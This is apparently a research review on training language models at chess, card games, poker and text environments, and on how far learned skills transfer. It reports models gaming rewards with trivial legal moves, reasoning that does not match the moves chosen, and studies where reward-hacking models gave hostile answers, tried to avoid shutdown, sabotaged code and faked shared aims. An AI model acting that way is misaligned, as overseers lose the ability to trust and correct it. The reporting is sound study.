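Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) avoids the rating problem by using 100 new positions, each with a single best move. In December 2025 the best model found fewer than 40% of the moves. Five human players each tried 20 positions. The best two, rated 2,400 and 2,035, got 75%, and the other three got 40–50%. Their sample was slightly harder than the full set, so the best model was probably a little worse than the weakest player. That result is a year old, so it is weak evidence about current models.

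### Practice that stopped helping

Nobody had trained those general models specifically to win at chess, as far as their makers have said. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, tried to train models for chess with reinforcement learning. They used three small models, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, and trained them on 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles. Each prompt gave the position and a list of the legal moves. The model reasoned, named a move and received a score, which the GRPO algorithm used to update the model.

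The researchers compared two kinds of score. The sparse one gave 1 point for the best move and 0 for any other move. The dense one was the probability of winning after the move, as estimated by a purpose-built chess network with 270 million weights.

Suppose a model tries four different moves, none of them the best, with winning probabilities of 70%, 60%, 50% and 40%. Under the sparse score all four get zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. Under the dense score the mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation 0.11, so the advantages are about +1.3, +0.4, −0.4 and −1.3, and the model learns to prefer the better moves among the four.

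In line with this, the sparse score failed completely for two of the three models, while the dense score generally worked better and beat supervised fine-tuning on the best moves. But every model stopped improving once it solved 25–30% of puzzles. A player rated 1,800 solves about 66%, and the network that did the scoring solves 95% with about a thirtieth as many weights as the Llama model. That network was trained on 15 billion scored moves, so this isn't a like-for-like comparison of architectures, but it does show how little chess the language models had learned.

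Hwang and colleagues suspected that the models didn't know enough chess before RL. To rule out poor reasoning as the cause, they trained two models to imitate 1,000 chess analyses by OpenAI's o3 before repeating the RL. The models wrote fuller analyses but reached a similar plateau, and Llama did worse than before.

The researchers then tested the models' basic chess knowledge. All the models scored 0.0% when asked to write out the position that would result from one to five legal moves. When given two candidate moves, the versions trained to follow instructions picked the better one 52–54% of the time, barely better than chance.

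The 0.0% probably exaggerates the problem, because one wrong character in the compressed notation for a position makes the answer wrong. The coin-flip result is harder to dismiss. Even so, these tests only found weak knowledge and a plateau in the same models. To show that one caused the other, somebody had to add the knowledge and repeat the RL. (Poor exploration was probably part of the trouble too, given the gains from the masking method described earlier.)

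### Teaching the game first

Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, came close to running that experiment. They started from the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models that had failed the basic tests. They fine-tuned it on chess data, then trained it with RL on four tasks: play a move, pick the best of five moves, pick the worst of five, and list the legal moves of one piece. For the first task, the model got no list of legal moves.

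They measured a move's quality by its rank among the legal moves. If there are n legal moves and the engine ranks the chosen one r-th, the quality is

(n − r) / (n − 1),

so the best move scores 1, the worst 0 and a random one 0.5 on average. The table compares their best model with gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI that had done better than two other leading open models in their tests.

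| Test | Qwen2.5-7B at the start | After fine-tuning | After RL | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays a legal move | 8% | 54% | 98% | 94% |
| Average quality of its legal moves | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Picks the best of five moves | 19% | 31% | 62% | 57% |
| Picks the worst of five moves | 21% | 31% | 64% | 79% |
| Answers factual questions about the board | 32% | 59% | 82% | 99.5% |
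| Finds checkmate in unusual positions | 0% | 11% | 15% | 78% |

In a position with 30 legal moves, a quality of 0.83 means choosing roughly the sixth-best move on average, and 0.66 roughly the eleventh. So the small model had become better than a much larger one at choosing moves. It was much worse at checkmates in unusual positions, which its RL training hadn't covered. It also played poorly in complete games against o3. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suspect this is because they trained it mostly on positions from the middle and end of games, which left its openings weak.

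Fine-tuning alone barely improved move quality, from 0.56 to 0.58. Its benefit appeared only when RL was applied to the fine-tuned model.

### Which data made practice work

Before the final runs, Dionisopoulos and colleagues tried smaller data mixtures, each with 15 million fine-tuning tokens and about 8,000 RL problems. The first column of figures gives the share of tokens that a very small model could predict with near certainty after brief training on that kind of data. "Trivial moves" are moves such as pushing a pawn at the edge of the board or shuffling a rook back and forth.

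| Main data in the mixture | Predictable tokens | Move quality after RL | Trivial moves after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers by the larger model Llama 4 Maverick | 21% | 0.60 | 48% |
| Explanations of engine moves by larger models | 10% | 0.54 | 42% |
| Factual questions about the board | 63% | 0.54 | 40% |
| An engine's search written out in words | 71% | 0.53 | 46% |
| The best move and nothing else | 29% | 0.71 | 31% |
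| The best line of play, four to six moves long | 24% | 0.63 | 64% |

(In the best line, each player's turn counts as one move. The line ends with an estimate of how much the position has changed.)

The written-out search contains no errors and shows how to compare moves, but most of its tokens belong to stock phrases, which the model soon memorises without learning any chess. Bare moves are hard to predict unless the model has worked out something about the position. Being hard to predict isn't enough, though, because the larger models' explanations were the least predictable and still did badly. They were mostly prose and contained mistakes, such as a claim that one side was a pawn down when it wasn't.

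When the mixture of training data was poor, the model often learned during RL to score without playing well. After fine-tuning and RL on only the task of playing a move, the share of legal moves rose from 34% to 82%, but the quality of those moves fell from 0.63 to 0.52. More than half of them were trivial, such as pushing an edge pawn, which is nearly always legal and so avoids the penalty for an illegal move. Training on all four tasks reduced the share of trivial moves only slightly, to 48%. A mixture that combined best moves with several other kinds of data reduced it to 14%.

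### Reasons that don't match the moves

With more data, the mixtures built around best moves and best lines both led to strong play, but the models reasoned differently. In one example, a model trained mainly on best moves wrote about moving its king and activating its rooks, then answered with a pawn move it had never mentioned. Dionisopoulos and colleagues call this unfaithful reasoning. They had gpt-oss-120b score how effective, efficient and faithful the reasoning was, on a scale of 1 to 10. During RL the average fell from 5.0 to 2.2 for the best-move model and rose slightly, from 4.9 to 5.1, for the best-line model. (On faithfulness, the judge's scores agreed only moderately with those of two human experts, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.43.)

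They suggest that the best-move data trains the model to go from the board to a move without writing anything in between. RL rewards only the final move, so it can strengthen this direct route while the written reasoning stops affecting the move. A model trained on lines of play has practised writing a move, then the reply, then an estimate of the outcome, and it can use the same steps in its reasoning.

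The best-move model's reasoning was unfaithful, but its moves were better, with a quality of 0.82 against 0.75 for the best-line model. Its reasoning would still mislead a person who wanted to learn from the model or check its work. Reasoning and play also diverged in poker, where Dai and colleagues' self-play model gave more professional-sounding reasons while losing more chips. The best-line model was more stable during RL, which matters to anyone paying for a long training run. The model in the first table was trained on best moves and then best lines, and it had the highest move quality and mostly faithful reasoning.

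### The help of a list of legal moves

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested thirteen models in more than 800 complete games. None beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates amateur players. Some lost to a player that chose legal moves at random, mainly because they forfeited by giving illegal moves or unreadable answers.

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, which had been one of the weakest models. They first trained it to imitate conversations about chess, then to imitate well-played moves from the arena's games, along with the reasoning behind them. Finally, they used RL with scores from Stockfish. The model's rating rose from 1,335 to 1,612 after imitation and to 1,776 after RL. The 95% intervals for the two trained versions overlap, so the gain from RL is uncertain.

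These ratings also overstate how well the models play. The random player is rated 1,524 because so many opponents forfeited against it, and by the Elo formula the trained model would score only about 81% against it. The trained model solved 10.5% of puzzles, compared with 55.6% for o3 and 74.6% for Maia-1100.

The model's skill depended heavily on having a list of legal moves in the prompt. It chose one of Stockfish's top three moves 40% of the time with the list and 20% without it, compared with 15% for random legal moves. Dionisopoulos and colleagues' model learned to play legally without a list, probably because its training included so many bare moves and tasks about which moves are legal. For someone who only wants a good player, the list is an easy fix, since a few lines of code can produce it. But a model that needs the list to move legally can hardly look several moves ahead, because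 it has no lists for the later positions.

Liu and colleagues' "blindfold" games gave models the moves so far but no board, much as Carlini had done in 2023. Without a list of legal moves, DeepSeek-R1 made a legal move 83% of the time when it could see the board and 45% of the time when it had to reconstruct the board from the moves. The rate for o3 fell only from 98% to 87%. So by 2025, models that all reasoned at length still differed widely in how well they could keep track of a game.

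### Joining a language model to a chess network

Bhaskar and colleagues built their model, QUEEN, by combining SmolLM3, a general language model with 3 billion weights, with a 240-million-weight network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. They added layers that let the language model read the network's internal numbers for the 64 squares as it writes.

Bhaskar and colleagues first trained only these connections, using questions that a program could answer. The questions began with where the pieces stood and progressed to what could happen up to eight moves later. The researchers then trained the whole system to imitate 15,000 explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the final stage, QUEEN repeatedly named three promising moves, analysed the position after each, and combined those analyses into a better explanation of the original position, which became new training data. Seven rounds of this raised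 its rating from 1,782 to 2,697, close to the median grandmaster's. AlphaZero learned from its own search in a similar way, but with numbers instead of text.

Most of QUEEN's playing strength comes from its chess network. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), Bhaskar and colleagues rate the network alone at 2,987, so it would score about 84% of the points against QUEEN. Without the network, the language model is rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. That rating isn't a fair measure of what a language model can learn, because this one was trained to rely on the network. But QUEEN is evidence for Clark's view that strong play needs a purpose-built part. The language model adds explanations, which such a part can't give.

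### Eight card games by imitation

Wang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?*, fine-tuned language models to imitate strong players of eight games, without using RL. For mahjong, they used records of expert human games. For the other seven, they had strong programs play and kept the winners' decisions. Each prompt contained the rules, what the player could see and the legal actions. The training data included a million decisions for each of the three most complex games and 400,000 for each of the others.

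The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. DouDizhu is a Chinese game in which one landlord plays against two farmers, and Guandan is a related game for two teams. Scores for both are the share of games or rounds won. In Mahjong, first place earns 3 points and last place earns 0, so a player as good as its opponents would average 1.5. The remaining scores are average winnings in each game's own units.

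| Game | Opponent | Untrained | Trained on this game | Trained on all eight | Best untrained larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DouDizhu | Rule-based program | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Guandan | Rule-based program | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| Mahjong | Mortal, a strong program | 0.04 | 1.44 | 1.08 | 0.25 |
| Uno | Random player | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Gin rummy | Random player | −0.53 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
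| Leduc hold'em | Random player | 0.63 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 0.88 |
| Limit hold'em | Random player | 1.05 | 2.84 | 2.66 | 1.13 |
| No-limit hold'em | Random player | 1.25 | 7.75 | 4.86 | 3.21 |

The results in the first three rows are impressive because these are hard games with long sequences of decisions, and the model went from losing almost always to playing nearly as well as its teachers or, in mahjong, a strong program (although over only 50 games). The poker results are much less meaningful. A crude strategy can beat a random opponent at hold'em, so these scores don't show whether the model could compete with a competent player. Gin rummy was the exception, where GPT-4o without fine-tuning did better than the fine-tuned models.

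Imitation also copied a flaw in the data. A larger Qwen model won 86% of its DouDizhu games as the landlord but only 57% as a farmer. The two farmers win or lose together, so keeping the winners' decisions for training also kept bad moves by farmers whose partners had won the game. Wang and colleagues suspect that this is why every model was weaker as a farmer.

Training on one game could improve play at another with similar rules. Training on Guandan alone raised the DouDizhu win rate from 9% to 29%, though training on DouDizhu had almost no effect on Guandan. A model trained only on Leduc hold'em, a tiny version of poker, scored 7.58 at no-limit hold'em, nearly as much as a model trained on no-limit itself. Training on mahjong made the model worse at both DouDizhu and no-limit hold'em.

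Wang and colleagues conclude that dissimilar games conflict, because most scores outside DouDizhu and Guandan fell when one model learned all eight games. Part of the drop may have occurred simply because the combined training used fewer examples of each game, such as 100,000 instead of 400,000 for no-limit hold'em. The researchers chose amounts that seemed sufficient, but didn't train single-game models on those smaller amounts for comparison.

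Learning the games also made the models significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Another round of fine-tuning, on 60,000 examples from those subjects and 8,000 from the games, restored part of the lost ability and left most game scores about the same. A developer who wants one model for both poker and general use therefore has to keep training it on general subjects.

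### Why some models improved and others stalled

Tic-tac-toe is the easy end of the scale. It has 5,478 possible positions, while Liu and colleagues put chess at about 10^47.

| Case | Training before RL | Score used in RL | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe (Fiorucci) | 200 examples | Result of the game | 85 draws in 100 games against perfect play |
| Chess (Hwang and colleagues) | None, or 1,000 written analyses | Best move, or chance of winning | Stalled at 25–30% of puzzles |
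| Chess (Liu and colleagues) | Chess conversations and reasoned moves | Stockfish's grades | Large gain, mostly with a list of legal moves |
| Chess (Dionisopoulos and colleagues) | 120 million tokens, many of them bare moves | Move rank and three other tasks | Chose better moves than gpt-oss-120b |
| Eight card games (Wang and colleagues) | 400,000 to a million decisions per game | No RL | Near the teachers in the hardest games |

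In a game as small as tic-tac-toe, a model can see most of the positions during practice, so it can learn from the result of the game alone. Schmied and colleagues' small model went from losing to drawing against a perfect opponent without first imitating other players. In chess, nearly every position after the opening is new, so the model needs knowledge that applies to positions it has never seen.

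The clearest difference between the chess models that stalled and those that didn't is how much they knew about chess when RL began, and what form that knowledge took. Model size doesn't explain the difference, and neither does the score, because Hwang and colleagues graded every move and still reached a plateau. A thousand well-written analyses didn't help, but a very large number of plain moves did. This supports Hwang and colleagues' diagnosis but contradicts their conclusion that the knowledge has to come from pretraining, since supervised fine-tuning can supply it later.

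The comparison is imperfect because Dionisopoulos and colleagues also used more varied RL tasks and didn't report results on the Lichess puzzles where the earlier models had stopped improving. A cleaner test would be to train their fine-tuned model and the original Qwen2.5-7B with the same RL, then score both on those puzzles.

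## Whether a skill learned in one environment carries over to other tasks

Training a model to play poker is more useful if it also makes the model better at other tasks. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with card games, training did this in some cases but not others.

Xi and colleagues ran a broader study with RL, which used five text environments and included the WebShop experiment described earlier. In WebShop, the model searches an online shop and buys a product that fits a description. In SearchQA, it answers factual questions with a search engine. In TextCraft, it plays a crafting game in the style of Minecraft. In AlfWorld, it does household chores, and in BabyAI, it moves around a grid to reach or pick up objects. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5, with 3 billion and 7 billion weights.

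### From easy tasks to hard ones

Xi and colleagues split each environment's tasks into easy and hard by how well the larger model did on them before training. They trained some copies of the models on only the easy tasks. The smaller model's score on hard chores rose from 8 to 82 out of 100, and its score on hard crafting tasks rose from 2.3 to 49.4. Scores improved least on SearchQA, where training the larger model on easy questions raised its score on hard ones from 10.4 to 21.1. Even training on the hard questions raised it only to 27.0.

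The models also took fewer turns to finish tasks. In BabyAI, the smaller model needed 10.8 turns per task before training and 4.2 after training on the easy tasks.

Training on easy tasks before hard ones gave the best overall score in five of the ten combinations of model and environment. The researchers recommend this order, but the advantage was usually a few points at most.

The hard tasks in these tests used the same actions and rules as the easy ones. A skill can still fail when the best strategy changes, as happened when SpinGPT played deep-stack poker the way it had learned to play with short stacks.

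### From one environment to another

The table shows the larger model's scores after training in a single environment.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | AlfWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
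| AlfWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, the larger model gained 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in the others. The smaller model gained 51 and 3.3. Most of the changes in the other environments were improvements (15 of 20 for the larger model and 13 of 20 for the smaller), so some transfer is normal, but the average gain there was about a twelfth of the gain in the training environment or less.

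The largest transfer was from SearchQA to WebShop, at 18.5 points. Before training, the model tended to paste the shopper's whole request into the search box and pick something irrelevant from the results. By practicing with a search engine, it learned to search for the key details and pull the useful parts out of a long page. Transfer in the opposite direction was only 2.1 points. SearchQA rewards only an exact answer, and a model trained in AlfWorld would repeat nearly the same failed search until it ran out of turns.

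Performance on AlfWorld was also hard to improve by training in other environments. AlfWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid action, which gives a model trained with more helpful feedback no indication of what it did wrong.

### Whether a list of valid actions causes the failure

BabyAI is the only one of the five environments that gives the model a list of valid actions at every step. After training in BabyAI, the larger model's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues say that the model came to depend on the list and could no longer reliably choose valid actions without it. They inferred this from the model's behaviour and didn't train a copy without the list for comparison. Their explanation also doesn't fit the smaller model's results well, because the same training raised its WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4.

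A student replication ran the missing comparison with the 3-billion-weight model. One copy was trained in BabyAI with the list, while another was given only a few fixed examples of how to write an action.

| Training | BabyAI with the list | BabyAI without the list | AlfWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 18.8 | 1.3 |
| With the list | 32.1 | 27.3 | 1.3 |
| With fixed examples | 32.3 | 28.1 | 1.3 |

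Training with the list didn't make the model more dependent on it. Removing the list lowered the score of the copy trained with it by 4.8 points, compared with 4.2 for the copy trained without it and 8.5 for the untrained model. Adding a similar list to AlfWorld made no difference to scores.

The AlfWorld scores are weak evidence, though, because a score of 1.3% is one success in 80 games, which left almost no room for a drop. The students didn't test WebShop or the 7-billion-weight model, where the large drop had occurred. Their training also raised the BabyAI score by only 5 points, while Xi and colleagues' training raised it by 25. The replication makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

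One AlfWorld transcript suggests a different cause: the trained model may have carried over a habit from BabyAI that did not suit AlfWorld. The task was to heat an apple and put it in the bin. The model found no apple in the fridge, took a potato instead, and repeatedly tried to put it in the microwave or cool it. In BabyAI, the best approach is usually to go straight to an object in view, but AlfWorld requires searching several places and remembering what has been done to each object.

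### Training in several environments in turn

A developer who wants a model to learn several skills can train it in one environment after another, but each new skill may overwrite the last. Xi and colleagues tested this with the larger model on all 20 ordered pairs of their environments and report little forgetting. For example, the model scored 86.5 on the WebShop shopping task after training on it, and 86.3 after further training on TextCraft.

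In 15 of the 20 pairs, the model ended up worse at the second environment than a model trained only there, and the average shortfall over all 20 was 2.3 points. These final scores don't support the paper's claim that the second environment's score generally matched or exceeded what training there alone would give. The model also lost an average of 2.0 points in the first environment. The worst case was BabyAI after AlfWorld, at 75.6 instead of 88.8. These losses are still small compared with the gains from training, which ranged from 15 to 65 points.

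The order of training had a large effect on how well the model did in environments it had never trained in. Training in BabyAI and then SearchQA raised its TextCraft score from 33.6 to 40.6, while the reverse order lowered it to 25.0. The researchers suggest that BabyAI is the easier starting point because it gives more feedback. When they trained the model in all five environments one after another, in a few different orders, the results were about as good as when they mixed all the tasks from the start.

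### Transfer from simulated office work

The strongest claim of wide transfer comes from Surge AI, a company that sells training environments. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's simulated support desk for a fictional seller of computer parts. It has 23 tools and more than 2,500 linked records of customers, orders, products and policies. In one task, the model must check whether the parts in a customer's order work together, suggest a replacement and recalculate the price.

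Experts wrote a list of criteria for each task. During training, another language model judged the final answer, and the reward was the share of criteria the answer met. The test counted a task as passed only if the answer met every criterion. The researchers trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion weights, in one pass through 1,000 tasks. Its pass rate on 150 held-out tasks rose from 25.37% to 36.76%.

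| Outside test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Retail (customer service for a shop) | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks in 32 applications) | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| BFCL Parallel (several function calls at once) | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| BFCL Simple (simple function calls) | 91.5% | 93.5% |

The gain of 7.4 points on τ²-Bench Retail is the least surprising, because that test also involves serving a shop's customers. Toolathlon is better evidence of broad transfer. Its 108 tasks include managing servers and grading coursework, and the share that the model solved in all three attempts rose from 9.3% to 17.6%. Toolathlon also scores what the model did in the software, so learning to get high marks from a language-model judge wouldn't raise the score.

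Surge has an obvious interest in this result, which rests on one training run of one model. The paper says the environment's quality, diversity and realism are "consistent with" the transfer, and the abstract of *Corecraft* (Mehta, 2026), a workshop poster at the ICLR conference, attributes the transfer to them outright. But the environment wasn't compared with a cheaper or less realistic one. Training in Du and colleagues' CodeGym, which isn't realistic at all, raised a different model's score by 8.7 points on an earlier version of the same customer-service test. So realism may help, but a model can make a similar gain without it.

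### Self-play on small games and mathematics

If a model could learn to reason better from simple games, developers could get practice tasks almost for free. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game, then tested them on eight benchmarks, six of them in mathematics. None of the games involved the benchmark problems.

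Their method, also called SPIRAL, scores a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. It keeps a running average b of the reward R for each role in each game, and the advantage is the difference:

b ← αb + (1 − α)R, and A = R − b.

If the player who moves first in tic-tac-toe averages 0.4 and the other player averages −0.4, subtracting each player's average from their score makes a draw count as −0.4 for the first player and +0.4 for the second. This is fair because the second player did better than usual. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped reasoning and wrote only their moves.

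| Starting model | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 | +10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 49.6 | +10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 33.8 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.9 | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 61.8 | +1.4 |

Training on Kuhn poker alone, a three-card game, raised the first model's average to 43.4, which was nearly the whole effect. Training the model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised its average to only 39.7.

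The top three models in the table had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and much of their gain may come from learning to give usable answers. Their results at games suggest this. Before any game training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, fewer than the 24.5% won by a player moving at random. At Pig, a dice game, it won 0.2%, while an instruction-tuned model with no game training won 97.6%. Over six games, the instruction-tuned model averaged 57.6%, compared with 59.5% for the self-play model. It was also better at negotiation, even though the self-play model had practised that.

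Self-play probably taught the models more than how to format an answer, because the results depended on the opponent. Practice against a random player made the models worse, and practice against a fixed one stopped helping once they had found its weaknesses. But for a model that already answers questions well, the evidence supports a gain of only one or two points.

*STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reran SPIRAL's official code, and the results only partly matched the original. On AMC-23, a set of competition problems, the rerun scored 45%, below the untrained model's 50%, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. AMC-23 has only 40 problems, so the drop in the rerun amounts to two problems and could easily be chance. On the much larger MATH500 set, the rerun scored about 71%, compared with 78.2% in the original paper. The rerun did confirm a large improvement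 on a third test, Minerva Math, from 24.3% to 42.3%.

Feng and colleagues' own method, Stratagem, tries to reward the reasoning that is most likely to transfer. GPT-4 reads a sample of the games and gives each of them two marks, and the other games receive the average marks of their batch. The first mark, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how general the reasoning is. "List the cases and compare their expected values" scores high, and "a bet usually means a strong card" scores low. The other, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning develops from turn to turn. The new advantage is

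A × φ + 0.2ψ.

If a win has an advantage of 1, the most general and developed reasoning raises it to 1.2, while the least general and developed lowers it to −0.2. As an odd side effect, the formula does not penalize a player who loses through narrow reasoning (φ = 0).

Stratagem raised the score on the 2024 AIME, a high-school math competition, from 10% to 20%, or three more correct answers out of 30. The 10-point gain on a programming test is more convincing. But the training also used marks from GPT-4, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from playing games. For an instruction-tuned model, the paper compares Stratagem only with SPIRAL and gives no score for the model before this training.

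*GIFT* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) started with instruction-tuned models and trained them against a fixed opponent instead of by self-play. The games were tic-tac-toe, a set of one-move strategy games, and Who's the Spy, in which players try to spot the one with a different secret word. Training the 7-billion-weight model on a single game changed its MATH500 score by between −4.8 and +3.6 points. The test has only 500 problems, so changes of that size could be due to chance.

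The paper's main reported result is that adding games to mathematics training improves general ability from 42.00 to 57.39. The 42.00 looks like a mistake, because it should be the average of four test scores, and those average 52.51. With 52.51 as the baseline, the improvement is 4.9 points instead of 15.4. The untrained model averaged 53.36, so the gain over no training is about 4 points.

### One model trained on a hundred games

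*GlyphBench* (September 2026) made a much larger test possible. It has more than 360 tasks, including puzzles, mazes, dungeon exploration and arcade games, all drawn as grids of text symbols. Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 of these tasks for 100 steps. The model's average score on new instances of those 100 tasks rose from 0.012 to 0.319, on a scale from −1 to 1.

For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of the model on 100 mathematics problems and 100 programming problems by the same method. All the copies then attempted 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a separate collection of logic, algebra and other puzzles.

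| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 56.0% |
| Programming | 59.0% |
| Mathematics | 62.3% |
| Games | 63.5% |

This result is better controlled than SPIRAL's, because the starting model already answered questions well and the other copies show what ordinary RL would have done. The lead over the mathematics copy is small, at 1.2 points (95% interval 0.4 to 2.0), but statistically clear for these copies. It held only when answers could run to 32,000 tokens. The mathematics copy did better with limits of 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, and at 16,000 the difference was too small to tell which copy was better.

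Part of the gain from training on games may come from finishing more answers within the token limit, which is useful but isn't the same as learning to reason better. The untrained model hit the 32,000-token limit on 22.6% of its attempts, and the game-trained copy on 6.5%, a difference of about 16 percentage points. If slightly less than half of those extra finished answers were correct, they would account for the whole improvement over the untrained model.

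The gains didn't carry over to every task. On mathematics competitions, the score went from 78.6% to 78.4%. On two tests of repairing real software, one score fell by 2.4 points and the other rose by 0.9, but neither change was distinguishable from chance. Each kind of training was run only once. Nobody tested the trained model on GlyphBench games it hadn't practised, which would have been the most direct test of whether skill at a hundred games helps with another one.

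### Whether general training makes narrow environments unnecessary

A developer could also skip the poker environment and wait for the next general model. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) is the usual evidence for waiting. OpenAI built o1-ioi by giving its o1 model extra RL on programming and a hand-designed procedure for choosing which solutions to submit. This raised its rating on the contest site Codeforces from 1,673 to 2,214. The later general model o3 reached 2,724 without a hand-designed selection procedure.

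But OpenAI had trained o3 with more RL than before, and that training included programming. The comparison shows that broad training on a larger scale beat a specialised version of an older model, and that hand-written procedures soon became unnecessary. It doesn't show that a model doesn't need practice at the task.

Later results follow a similar pattern. Without Surge's training, GPT-5.1 at a high reasoning setting passed 36.86% of the held-out Corecraft tasks, almost exactly the same share as GLM 4.6 after training. In GlyphBench, the larger general model Qwen3.8-27B outscored Qwen3.5-4B by an average of 0.436 on 303 tasks before either was trained there. The smaller model gained less than that, 0.307, from training on its 100 tasks. General models have also become much better at poker without being trained for it.

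If a general model will soon pick up a skill anyway, training in a narrow environment may therefore give only a temporary lead. But the leading laboratories buy large numbers of these environments, as Barber and Denain's interviews show, and use them to train general models. The choice is often between training on one task now and adding that task to a much larger training mixture.

Waiting also makes less sense when the goal is the best possible play. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, models improved far more at a task by training in its own environment than by training in others, and no published result shows a general model matching a poker solver without outside help.

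### Unwanted carry-over

Training a model on one task can make it worse at others. Learning card games by imitation caused such losses, and RL can too. When Lyu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight model on mathematics alone, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 71.4 to 66.5. Training on any one of their games left that score about the same or slightly higher.

Mixing mathematics and all three games gave an average of 53.0 on the four general tests, no better than the untrained model. Updating the model on one task at a time, in rotation, gave 57.4. Lyu and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients for two tasks (the directions in which their errors increase), η the size of each step and H₂ the matrix that describes how g₂ changes as the weights θ change. After a step on task 1 and then one on task 2, the weights are approximately

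θ − η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁.

The first two terms match a single mixed update. Averaged over both task orders, the last term moves the weights towards values where g₁ and g₂ point in more similar directions, so that progress on one task does less harm to the other. But this term is scaled by η², which is tiny in this kind of training. A simpler explanation is that rotating between tasks keeps the noisy scores of one task from distorting the update for another.

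Imitation seems more likely than RL to hurt a model's performance on other tasks. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with SPIRAL, imitating expert games lowered the DeepSeek model's average on the eight benchmarks from 60.4 to 58.3, while RL through self-play on the same games raised it slightly.

A model that learns to exploit a grader on some tasks can also do so on others. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on about a thousand examples of gaming the score on tasks such as writing short poems and simple functions. The models then gamed the score in new settings. GPT-4.1 also began to give hostile answers to unrelated questions and tried to avoid being shut down, although its training examples contained nothing dangerous.

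That experiment used imitation, whereas MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested RL in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real environments where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and in separate tests it sabotaged code and pretended to share its developer's aims. When the training instructions said cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated but mostly didn't develop the other behaviours.

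A good poker player has to bluff, so a developer might worry that rewarding bluffs would make a model less honest with its users. Neither study rewarded bluffing, but the result with changed instructions suggests the risk is fairly low, since the rules of poker openly allow bluffing. A model that used the code interpreter to read the dealer's memory would be much closer to the cheating in Anthropic's experiment. A developer could check for both risks by giving the model the same tests of honesty and cheating before and after its poker training.

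### What predicts transfer

Transfer is best supported between tasks that share a sub-skill. Learning to search helped with shopping, and learning to handle one shop's customers helped with another's. But it is hard to identify the shared skill beforehand. SearchQA and WebShop both involve searching, yet transfer between them was large in only one direction. Liu and colleagues thought that Kuhn poker taught reasoning about probability, because their poker specialist won 91.7% of its games of Pig against specialists in the other two games. However, all three specialists won more than 97% of their Pig games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, so poker training gave no visible advantage there.

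A model may need a familiar interface to use a skill it already has. Creus Castanyer and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same survival game in three formats. It earned 11.4% of the maximum reward with a grid of symbols, 3.7% with pictures and 0.3% with a list of coordinates. But a shared interface isn't enough for a skill to carry over, as the student replication showed when it added BabyAI's list to AlfWorld. For poker, a developer should therefore test transfer with the cards and bets written in the format the model practised with, and then in a different one.

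The evidence that training on varied tasks helps is weaker than the popularity of the approach suggests. Adding two more games to Kuhn poker raised SPIRAL's average score by only 1.1 points. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, training on tic-tac-toe alone gave a higher general average (56.3) than training on a simple mixture of mathematics and three games (53.0). Training on GlyphBench's hundred games clearly improved performance on other puzzles, but no model was trained on just ten games for comparison. Variety seems to help when the training keeps the tasks from interfering with one another.

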